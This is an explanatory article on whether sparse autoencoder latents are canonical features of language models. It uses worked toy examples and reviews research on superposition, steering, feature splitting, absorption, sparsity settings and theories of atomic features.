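# Are sparse autoencoder features canonical, and what can steering experiments show about them?

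## What a sparse autoencoder computes, and what "canonical" would mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers at one point in the larger network's computation and approximately rebuilds it by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. It became popular because many of the learned directions are active only on inputs that a person can describe in a few words, such as French text or mentions of a particular bridge. In steering, researchers add one of these directions to the larger network's activity while it runs, and the output often shifts to match the description.

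Many researchers call the directions an SAE learns the model's "features", which suggests that the SAE has found the parts from which the network builds its own representations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubted this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. Most of the dispute is about those three properties, which are hard to define precisely without first looking at what an SAE computes.

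### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. In GPT-2 Small, an old language model that many of the experiments use, each activation has 768 entries.

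It would be convenient if each entry, or each artificial neuron, stood for one thing. Mostly they don't. A single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with one another, so researchers look at directions instead, a direction being a fixed pattern across all the entries at once. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the network encodes a concept as such a direction, and the activation extends further along it the more strongly the concept is present. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum:

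x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of the i-th feature and aᵢ is its strength on the current input. A *feature* is a property that the network itself represents, regardless of the tool used to look for it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts work this way, from a weak version, that only some do. It reports considerable support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one.

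A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, a network can store them along slightly overlapping directions and tolerate the occasional interference. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a tiny network was trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and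 at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of how superposition can lose information. Three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and their strengths are zero or positive. When only one is active, a simple readout recovers its strength exactly by projecting the activation onto each direction and setting negative results to zero. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is the zero vector. No readout can then distinguish this case from the one where no feature is active, so superposition works to the extent that such coincidences are rare.

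The idea that large language models store their features in superposition is still a hypothesis. We would expect superposition to produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose that activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions. One can then try to learn the directions from a large pile of activations. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, both did this with SAEs. The calculation has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

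z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b′

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix E, adds a learned offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The result is the *code* z. The decoder multiplies z by a second learned matrix D and adds another offset b′ to give the reconstruction x̂. Each row eᵢ of E and the matching column dᵢ of D make up one *latent*. The row determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and the column is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns together form the *dictionary*, whose width is usually much larger than the dimension of the activations. For example, according to Anthropic's summary, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents.

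Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make a loss small. For the ReLU version, the earlier of the two common designs, the loss on one activation is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the code's entries, weighted by λ. The function σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Designers therefore penalise the sum instead. Training could then halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

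The TopK version drops the penalty. Its σ keeps the k largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses the number of active latents. Among newer designs, BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

A made-up SAE with three latents for two-dimensional activations is small enough to calculate by hand. Its decoder offset b′ is zero.

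| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder offset | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the activation x = (3, 4), the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for latent 1, −6 + 4 = −2 for latent 2, and 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.5 = 4.5 for latent 3. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves the code z = (0, 0, 4.5). The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). This differs from x by (0.3, 0.4), so the squared error is 0.25. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75.

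The code (0, 0, 5) would have reconstructed x perfectly, but with a loss of 5. So the penalty pulls the latent's value below the accurate one, an effect researchers call shrinkage. A TopK version with k = 1 would also keep only latent 3. Its loss doesn't penalize the size of the value, so training could move the offset of −0.5 to zero and make the reconstruction exact.

### Why the dictionary is not a basis

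In linear algebra, a set of coordinate axes for a space (a *basis*) has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, and no direction is a combination of the others. These conditions guarantee that every vector has exactly one set of coordinates. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so the code is not a list of the activation's coordinates in this sense.

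An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so some of them must be combinations of others. In the example, d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. The activation (3, 4) can therefore be written exactly as 5d₃, as 3d₁ + 4d₂, as 1.5d₁ + 2d₂ + 2.5d₃, or as any of infinitely many other mixtures in between. Only sparsity singles out the first, which has one active latent and a penalty of 5. The second has two active latents and a penalty of 7, and the third has three and a penalty of 6.

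Sparsity does not always single out one decomposition, either. The activation (4, 4) equals both 4d₁ + 4d₂ and d₁ + 5d₃. Both decompositions are exact and use two latents, so a TopK loss with k = 2 is the same for each. The summed penalty of the ReLU version favors the second (6 against 8), but it would take a further argument to show that this preference reflects anything about the network. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, make the general point that several sparse codes can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed. Some theorems guarantee a unique code, but only under conditions on the dictionary and the data that an SAE may not meet.

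Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each input separately. An SAE encoder instead does one matrix multiplication and then sets low values to zero. Nelson and colleagues argue that this calculation is too simple to reproduce the search in general. For the input (4, 4), the encoder in the table returns neither exact decomposition. It sets latent 3 to 5.1 and the others to zero, which gives a reconstruction of (3.06, 4.08).

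### Adding, clamping and ablating

Since the reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, changing one latent's contribution amounts to adding some multiple of its decoder direction to the activation. There are three common ways to do it. To add a direction with strength α:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

To clamp a latent to a chosen value v, whatever its value zᵢ on this input:

x′ = x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

To ablate it, which is to clamp it to zero:

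x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

The network then continues from x′ instead of x. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the toy SAE, clamping latent 3 to 10 turns (3, 4) into (6.3, 8.4), and ablating it leaves (0.3, 0.4), the part that the reconstruction missed. All three formulas keep that part. An experimenter can instead replace the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, but this also removes the part that the reconstruction missed, and any change in the output may come from that loss.

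The only vector these formulas add is the decoder direction, dᵢ. The encoder contributes only the number zᵢ, which simple addition does not use. A latent's label, however, is based on a different vector, the encoder's eᵢ, because researchers (or a language model working for them) name a latent by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and describing what those inputs have in common.

In the toy SAE, the condition that activates a latent can differ from the effect of adding its decoder direction. Latent 1 is active when the first number of the activation exceeds the second, and a careful observer would label it that way, but its decoder direction only raises the first number. Adding one unit of d₁ to (3, 4) gives (4, 4). The encoder's result for latent 1 is now 4 − 4 = 0, so latent 1 is still inactive, while latent 3 has gone from 4.5 to 5.1. Anyone who ran the steered activation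 back through the encoder would conclude that the experiment had increased latent 3. The mismatch also affects ablation. Ablating latent 1 at (3, 4) changes nothing because its value there is zero, even though the activation extends three units along d₁.

The numbers in the table are contrived, but sparsity training can produce the same gap. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues with two perpendicular feature directions, w₁ and w₂, where the second feature occurs only with the first (as the word "short" occurs only with "begins with S"). Latent 1 has the encoder row w₁ − δw₂ and the decoder direction w₁, and latent 2 has the encoder row w₂ and the decoder direction w₂ + δw₁. For every δ between 0 and 1, the reconstruction is perfect, and the average sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ grows. At δ = 1, latent 1 is inactive whenever the second feature is present,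 even though its decoder direction is still w₁. Researchers call this *absorption*. The construction shows that a mismatched latent can lower the loss, but not that training always produces one.

It is less clear how common the mismatch is in practice. Shi and colleagues also describe a toy experiment by Bal with 22 known features, each closely matched by a decoder direction (cosine similarity above 0.90, where 1 means identical directions). In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched latents never became active when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 never did. However, Leask and colleagues compared latents across two SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and found that, once the cosine similarity between decoder directions exceeded 0.5, it predicted quite well how similarly the latents were active (a coefficient of determination of 0.87). A latent's decoder direction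 is therefore usually a good guide to when the latent is active, but this needs to be checked for the particular latent being studied.

### What it would take to be canonical

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is *unique*, *complete* and *atomic*. Unique means that there is only one such set, so independent attempts to find it should agree. Complete means that the set contains all the necessary features. Atomic means that the units can't be divided into smaller components.

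Any vector is the sum of two others, so every direction can be divided arithmetically. For example, d₃ above splits into d₁ and d₂. The atomicity requirement therefore has content only if the components must be units that the model also uses. Elhage and colleagues had a similar intuition when they remarked that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" seems to be a mixture of features. They also admitted that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Their working definition, which they called slightly circular, was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. So there is no settled standard for judging whether a latent is atomic.

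Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one property of a latent as evidence for another. The most modest claim is that a latent is *monosemantic*, meaning that it is active for one coherent concept. This claim is about the encoder, and we can test it by looking at the inputs that activate the latent. It does not imply that the network uses the concept. As Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature just because the feature is easy to describe in words.

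The claim that a latent is *causally relevant* concerns its decoder direction and has to be tested by intervention. Barez and colleagues suggest asking whether ablating the latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the effect is confined to that concept. A latent may pass only some of these tests. If ablating it changes little, for instance, the network may be expressing the concept through another mechanism. Even if a latent passes all three, other structures may have the same effects. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, which need not be the only or the complete representation of refusal.

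Calling a latent *atomic* is a stronger claim than calling it monosemantic or causally relevant. Leask and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and would need two to represent each coloured shape. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one per combination, and would need only one at a time, which is sparser. The larger SAE's "blue square" latent is monosemantic, because it is active only for blue squares. It is also causally relevant if adding it makes the network behave as though it had seen a blue square. But it is not atomic if the network computes colour and shape separately.

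Calling a latent *part of a canonical set* is a claim about the entire dictionary, so studying that latent alone cannot establish it. Even if every latent in a dictionary were atomic, the dictionary would not be canonical if it left out features that the network uses, or if a second training run that was no worse by any measure produced a different set of latents.

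## The view that a good enough SAE finds the model's own features

Some researchers think that a network stores a canonical set of features and that SAEs are already finding part of it. On this view, SAEs recover more of the set as dictionaries get wider and training improves, so if two SAEs learn different features, at least one of them is incomplete.

### Why dictionary learning looks like the right tool

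Templeton and colleagues call dictionary learning the natural approach for anyone who accepts both linear representation and superposition. SAEs are one version of dictionary learning.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had also tried to avoid superposition by training networks without it, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A small example shows why. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to two features. An SAE's squared-error loss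 doesn't create the same pressure, so they thought it made sense to leave the network as it was and separate the features in its activations afterwards.

They also preferred a simple encoder because a more powerful search might recover features from the activations that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers, so the network can probably read off whatever the encoder can. Nelson and colleagues treat the same simplicity as a defect, because the encoder can miss the best sparse code. Both points can be true, since an encoder that is too weak to find the best code may still be a fair model of what the next layer can use.

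### Two transformers, many dictionaries

*Towards Monosemanticity* tested the approach on one-layer transformers, which are about the smallest language models suitable for the test. Bricken and colleagues hoped that such a small model would have few enough "true features" for a modest dictionary to cover them all. They trained two transformers, A and B, on the same data with different seeds, then trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of each, using 8 billion activations and dictionary widths from 512 to 131,072.

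Some of the latents were very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated one latent and 98% of those where its value was above 5. The closest latent in transformer B's dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with it, meaning the two tended to rise and fall together on the same text. Latents for Hebrew and for DNA sequences had matches with correlations of 0.92.

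The team had picked those examples because they were easy to analyse. Across the whole 4,096-latent dictionary, the median correlation between a latent in A and its best match in B was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This is evidence that dictionary learning finds something that recurs across networks, and that latents match more closely than neurons do. The two dictionaries still differ considerably, since a correlation of 0.72 means that one latent accounts for only about half the variation in the other. The cause of the differences is hard to tell because both the transformer and the SAE changed between the two runs. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the poorly matched latents may reflect either different ways of dividing up the same features or real differences between the two transformers.

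Another worry is that the latents describe the text rather than the network. To check this, the team shuffled the entries in each of transformer A's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's latents were for single tokens. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts, and the team could not interpret most of these. So the trained network adds structure that the text alone does not supply. Even so, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. They said only that the matches between transformers suggest features exist beyond individual models.

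### Splitting and the "true features" conjecture

When the dictionary grew, one latent was replaced by several. Base64 is a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent was active on all base64 text. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents, which together were active on roughly the same text, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. This *feature splitting* seems to count against the idea that the network has a definite list of features, because it is unclear which dictionary contains the network's own base64 feature.

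The three latents were not arbitrary, though. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. This distinction helps the network predict the next token, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a token made of digits is probably not followed by another. The third latent was puzzling until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. It turned out to be active on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

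Bricken and colleagues explained splitting by conjecturing that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited width. These true features often form clusters with similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. For example, the features for full stops in different contexts would all make a space and a capital letter more likely. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each member of a cluster separately, so it covers the cluster with a single, more general latent. On this view, that latent splits in a larger dictionary because there are enough latents to distinguish more of the true features.

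If this conjecture is right, the choice of width matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary is a usable summary of a larger one. The conjecture also explains some odd latents in the small dictionaries that were active on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. In wider dictionaries, the team found many P latents, each for a different context. However, latents both split and merged from one width to the next instead of forming a neat tree, which makes it harder to see a wider dictionary as a more detailed version of a smaller one.

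The conjecture has a more serious problem in its literal form. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) studied the loss that combines squared error with a penalty on the sum of the code. He found that independent sparse features are stable solutions, which supports this view. But as the dictionary widens towards the limit, its categories become finer until every ray of data (every direction in which some activation points) has its own latent.

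The reason is simple if the decoder offset is zero. Each decoder direction has length 1, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. So for any code that reconstructs x exactly,

‖x‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …

The lowest possible penalty for encoding x is ‖x‖, and a single latent pointing straight at x achieves it. This is why, in the toy SAE, 5d₃ had a lower penalty than 3d₁ + 4d₂ as a description of (3, 4). With unlimited latents, minimizing this loss would produce a latent pointing at each training activation, whatever the network's features were. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than that (131,072 for 8 billion activations), so the conjecture could still hold at the widths people use. But anyone who holds it needs to say at what width the splitting should stop, or use a different loss.

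Dorrell's analysis also makes feature splitting a weaker objection to this view. He shows that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a latent for all base64 and a latent for digits in base64, even if the network represents both. So if the broad latent disappears, that isn't evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

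### What wider dictionaries added in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to a production model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sampled tokens. Roughly 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million SAE, 35% in the 4-million SAE and 65% in the 34-million SAE, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

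Latents split here too. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger SAEs, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes. So a larger SAE can add latents for new subjects as well as split existing ones.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even in their largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model probably contains many more features than they had found, and that larger SAEs might extract them.

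Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how common it is. The team checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it and had Claude describe the five most active latents. A human rater then judged whether any description singled out the concept. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one over the number of working latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs around a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

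The training loss would favour common concepts whether or not there is a definite list of features, because a latent that is useful on more tokens removes more of the total error. The finding therefore fits a definite list, with larger dictionaries adding the rarer features, but doesn't require one. A missing latent also doesn't mean that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Whether New York City should also have its own latent is again a question of atomicity, which frequency can't answer.

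The view also requires a way to tell when an SAE is good enough. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer's contribution to prediction was preserved when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The 4,096-latent SAE preserved 79% and the widest preserved 94.5%. This measures fidelity, so a dictionary of the wrong units could still score well. Templeton and colleagues call reconstruction and sparsity a proxy, and say it isn't clear what the "ground truth" objective is or how they would know they had balanced the two well.

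### A theory of atomic features

The strongest recent defence tries to replace the proxy with a theorem. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of M feature directions, with no negative strengths and at most K of them above zero. They also assume that the directions are well enough separated. If W is the matrix with the directions as its columns, then for some fixed γ > 0,

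‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

Under this condition, an activation has at most one code with K or fewer active features. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and W would send it to zero, which the condition rules out. The toy dictionary doesn't meet the condition for K = 2, because (4, 4) equals both 4d₁ + 4d₂ and d₁ + 5d₃, so their difference, 3d₁ + 4d₂ − 5d₃, is zero.

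The first theorem is about uniqueness and applies when the inputs are *rich*, which roughly means that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. No other well-separated dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active directions, and any other dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K. An alternative with the same M and K can differ only in the order of its directions. Peng and colleagues call the dictionary's directions *atomic* features.

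They explain the intuition with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" and drop "tree" and "sidewalk". To describe a tree on its own, this person would then need another word, "nosidewalk". The new vocabulary would have just as many words as the old one but require longer descriptions.

The theorem depends heavily on its richness assumption, which the coloured shapes example from Leask and colleagues doesn't meet. In that example, nine latents for combinations described each shape with one latent instead of two. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because every blue square could have the same activation, so one direction is enough. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, blue squares would spread over part of a plane, and one direction could not cover them. The theorem also requires combinations such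 as red with blue, which never occur when every shape has a single colour. Many real concepts exclude each other in this way. Any finite set of activations also lies on finitely many rays, so richness is a claim about all possible inputs that no training set can fully meet. As Peng and colleagues say, the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and its conclusion is so strong that one could take it as a reason to doubt the hypothesis behind it.

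Their second theorem, the *recovery principle*, is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries with fewer than M directions that reconstruct the activations only approximately. If the number of active latents is right and the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, such a dictionary recovers the most prevalent atomic features in its training data, and a wider dictionary recovers more of them. For any two features, the data must include inputs where each appears without the other, since features that always occur together can't be separated. A third theorem extends the result, with an adjustment, to hierarchies, where a general feature is present whenever a specific one is.

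Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with SAEs from 512 to 131,072 latents wide:

- About 70% of the features recovered at a width of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five of the wider SAEs.
- SAEs trained on five different kinds of data shared between 26% and 59% of their features, pair by pair. For principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.
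- In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest widths. In some cases a general feature faded as the dictionary grew and then came back.

The last result separates this theory from the 2023 conjecture. Bricken and colleagues treated the broad base64 latent as a substitute for narrower true features, which would replace it in a wide enough dictionary. Under the atomic theory, "base64" can be a feature in its own right and should reappear beside its subtypes. The result also seems to conflict with Dorrell's finding that an optimal dictionary can't hold both, but Dorrell's loss penalises every unit of activity, while Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents. Whether a general latent remains may therefore depend as much on how the SAE was trained as on the network.

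I would not call these results decisive, if only because the theory predicts that "many features persist" without specifying in advance how many differing latents would count against it. But 70% persistence across a 32-fold increase in width is much more than one would expect if every latent kept splitting. An earlier abstract, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, also reports features shared between SAEs trained on different embedding models. It remains to be seen whether the same holds for the token-by-token activations studied in most SAE research.

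He, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim less in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They present their SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models mainly as a practical resource, though they suggest that similar successes across model families reflect something general about how language models organise their representations. On the outputs of attention layers, however, their SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same sparsity. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause. If they are right, making a dictionary wider does not by itself bring it closer to the model's features.

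### What the view predicts

The view predicts that good SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds will mostly learn the same features. The overlap should be greatest for common features and should increase with better training. Latents that differ between runs should be either rare or not yet learned correctly.

If this view is right, widening the dictionary should add latents for rarer features while most existing latents stay the same. Splitting should slow and eventually stop. The two versions of the view differ on general latents, which the atomic theory predicts will return in wide dictionaries trained with suitable sparsity.

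Interventions are a partly independent check, because an SAE's training doesn't use the effects of its directions on the output. If a latent is a feature of the network, adding its direction should produce the labelled concept and ablating it should weaken that concept. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the Arabic latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic script, and Templeton and colleagues reported similar agreement between labels and effects when they steered Claude 3 Sonnet. If such agreement were uncommon, that would be evidence against the view. But a latent that merges several features should pass the same test. According to the 2023 conjecture, the single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary covers several true features with similar effects. If so, adding its direction would still make base64 more likely.

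## The view that latents depend on the dictionary and should be chosen for the task

Someone who doubts that a network has a canonical set of features can explain the base64 latents without the conjecture. One base64 latent was a good use of space in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three were in a dictionary of 4,096. On this view, a dictionary reflects both the network's activations and the width, sparsity and loss that researchers chose for the SAE. No dictionary is right for every question, so researchers should pick one that suits theirs.

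Leask and colleagues come close to this view. They swapped latents between SAEs of different widths, trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, and concluded that the choice of width is subjective. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

People who hold this view can accept Peng and colleagues' finding that about 70% of recovered features persisted in wider dictionaries. Latents are not arbitrary on this view, because the same activations constrain every SAE trained on them. Its holders deny only that there must be a right answer where dictionaries differ.

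### Why the loss rewards "blue square"

The main argument for the view is that an SAE's loss rewards short descriptions of the activations, and nothing in the loss refers to what the network does with them. The coloured shapes show the consequence. Suppose the network represents "blue" by a direction b and "square" by a direction s, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation for a blue square is b + s, which has length √2. A dictionary can describe it with two latents or with one:

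b + s = 1 × b + 1 × s

b + s = √2 × (b + s)/√2

Dividing by √2 in the second line gives the combined decoder direction a length of 1. Both descriptions are exact, so their squared error is zero. But the summed activation is 2 for the separate latents and about 1.41 for the "blue square" latent, so the ReLU losses are 2λ and about 1.41λ, respectively. A TopK SAE with k = 1 couldn't use the first description, because it needs two active latents.

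A dictionary with six latents is too small to give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so it does better with one for each of the three colours and three shapes. With nine latents, it can represent every coloured shape separately, and training favours this because it lowers the summed activation. With a third property, such as three sizes, there would be 27 combinations, and giving each its own latent would lower the summed activation from 3 to 1.73. Widening a dictionary can therefore take it further from the network's own units.

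The calculation assumes that "blue" and "square" always have the same strength. If "square" has a strength of 0.5, the combined latent's closest reconstruction is 0.75b + 0.75s. This leaves a squared error of 0.125 but lowers the summed activation from 1.5 to 1.06. Whether this lowers the total loss depends on λ, which the researcher sets. A wide enough dictionary could also include a second "blue square" latent for this ratio of strengths.

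A more general version of the argument compares two networks with identical activations at one layer. In the first, later layers read colour and shape separately. In the second, they look up each of the nine combinations in a kind of table. "Blue square" is then a composite in the first network and arguably atomic in the second, yet an SAE trained on that layer would be the same for both. Better training can't help, because the activations the SAE is trained on don't show how later layers use them. A defender of canonical features can reply that real networks probably store properties in the form they use. That may well be true, but the SAE's loss doesn't test this assumption.

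### Latents with holes

Colour and shape can each occur without the other, but when one feature implies another, the same pressure produces an effect that is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the team changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stayed inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features.

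This is the absorption described earlier. In the example of "starts with S" and "short", training gradually adds the S direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent. The "starts with S" latent then has less to contribute on this word, so its encoder can lower its activation there, eventually to zero. With decoder directions of length 1, the summed activation for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41. The reduction is the same as for the blue square, but here the general latent remains. It is still active on most words that begin with S, so its label looks right. Absorption can also happen when the two features don't always occur together. When feature 1 occurred with feature 0 in 95% of cases, the activation of the latent for feature 0 still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

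To look for absorption in a real language model, the team used a spelling task, where the correct answer is known for every token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to give the first letter of a word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, they found a layer-3 latent, number 6510, that seemed to represent "starts with S". As a classifier, it had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

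Latent 6510 was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But its activation was roughly five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. Ablating only the part of its direction that did not lie along the probe had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent whose label would suggest the word's meaning.

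Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it only includes cases where a single latent takes over completely. It also stops working after layer 17, since by then the model has moved the letter information to a different token.

This is strong evidence that an SAE's latents depend on its width and sparsity, but much weaker evidence that the network has no features of its own. The team could identify the cases latent 6510 missed only because a probe had found a "starts with S" direction and ablation had confirmed that the model used it, so the experiment itself relied on a feature of the network. Absorption is therefore compatible with a canonical set of features that SAEs distort.

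### Too few active latents, or too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents, affects which directions an SAE learns, though researchers often treat it as a trade-off between a simpler code and a more accurate one. Their smallest test used five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. Four of its latents each gained a positive component of the fifth feature, which tended to occur with the others. When the fifth feature instead tended to occur without the others, the component was negative.

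A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed features together but had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions. When an SAE can use only five latents for eleven features, it reconstructs better if each latent also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. Researchers commonly rank SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have ranked the mixed dictionary above the correct one.

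Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the decoder directions overlap, because in the artificial data this overlap was smallest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that value also did best at *sparse probing*, which tests how well a few latents can classify text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

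The result gives some support to both views. It shows that a published dictionary partly reflects a setting someone chose, but it suggests that the data determine a correct value for that setting. The correct value is hard to find in practice. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap hardly changed across a wide range of L0. At an L0 of 750, the setting seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The first-letter experiments on the same model favored different values. The cleanest letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The SAEs differed in design, so the comparison is rough, but the best L0 may well depend on the task.

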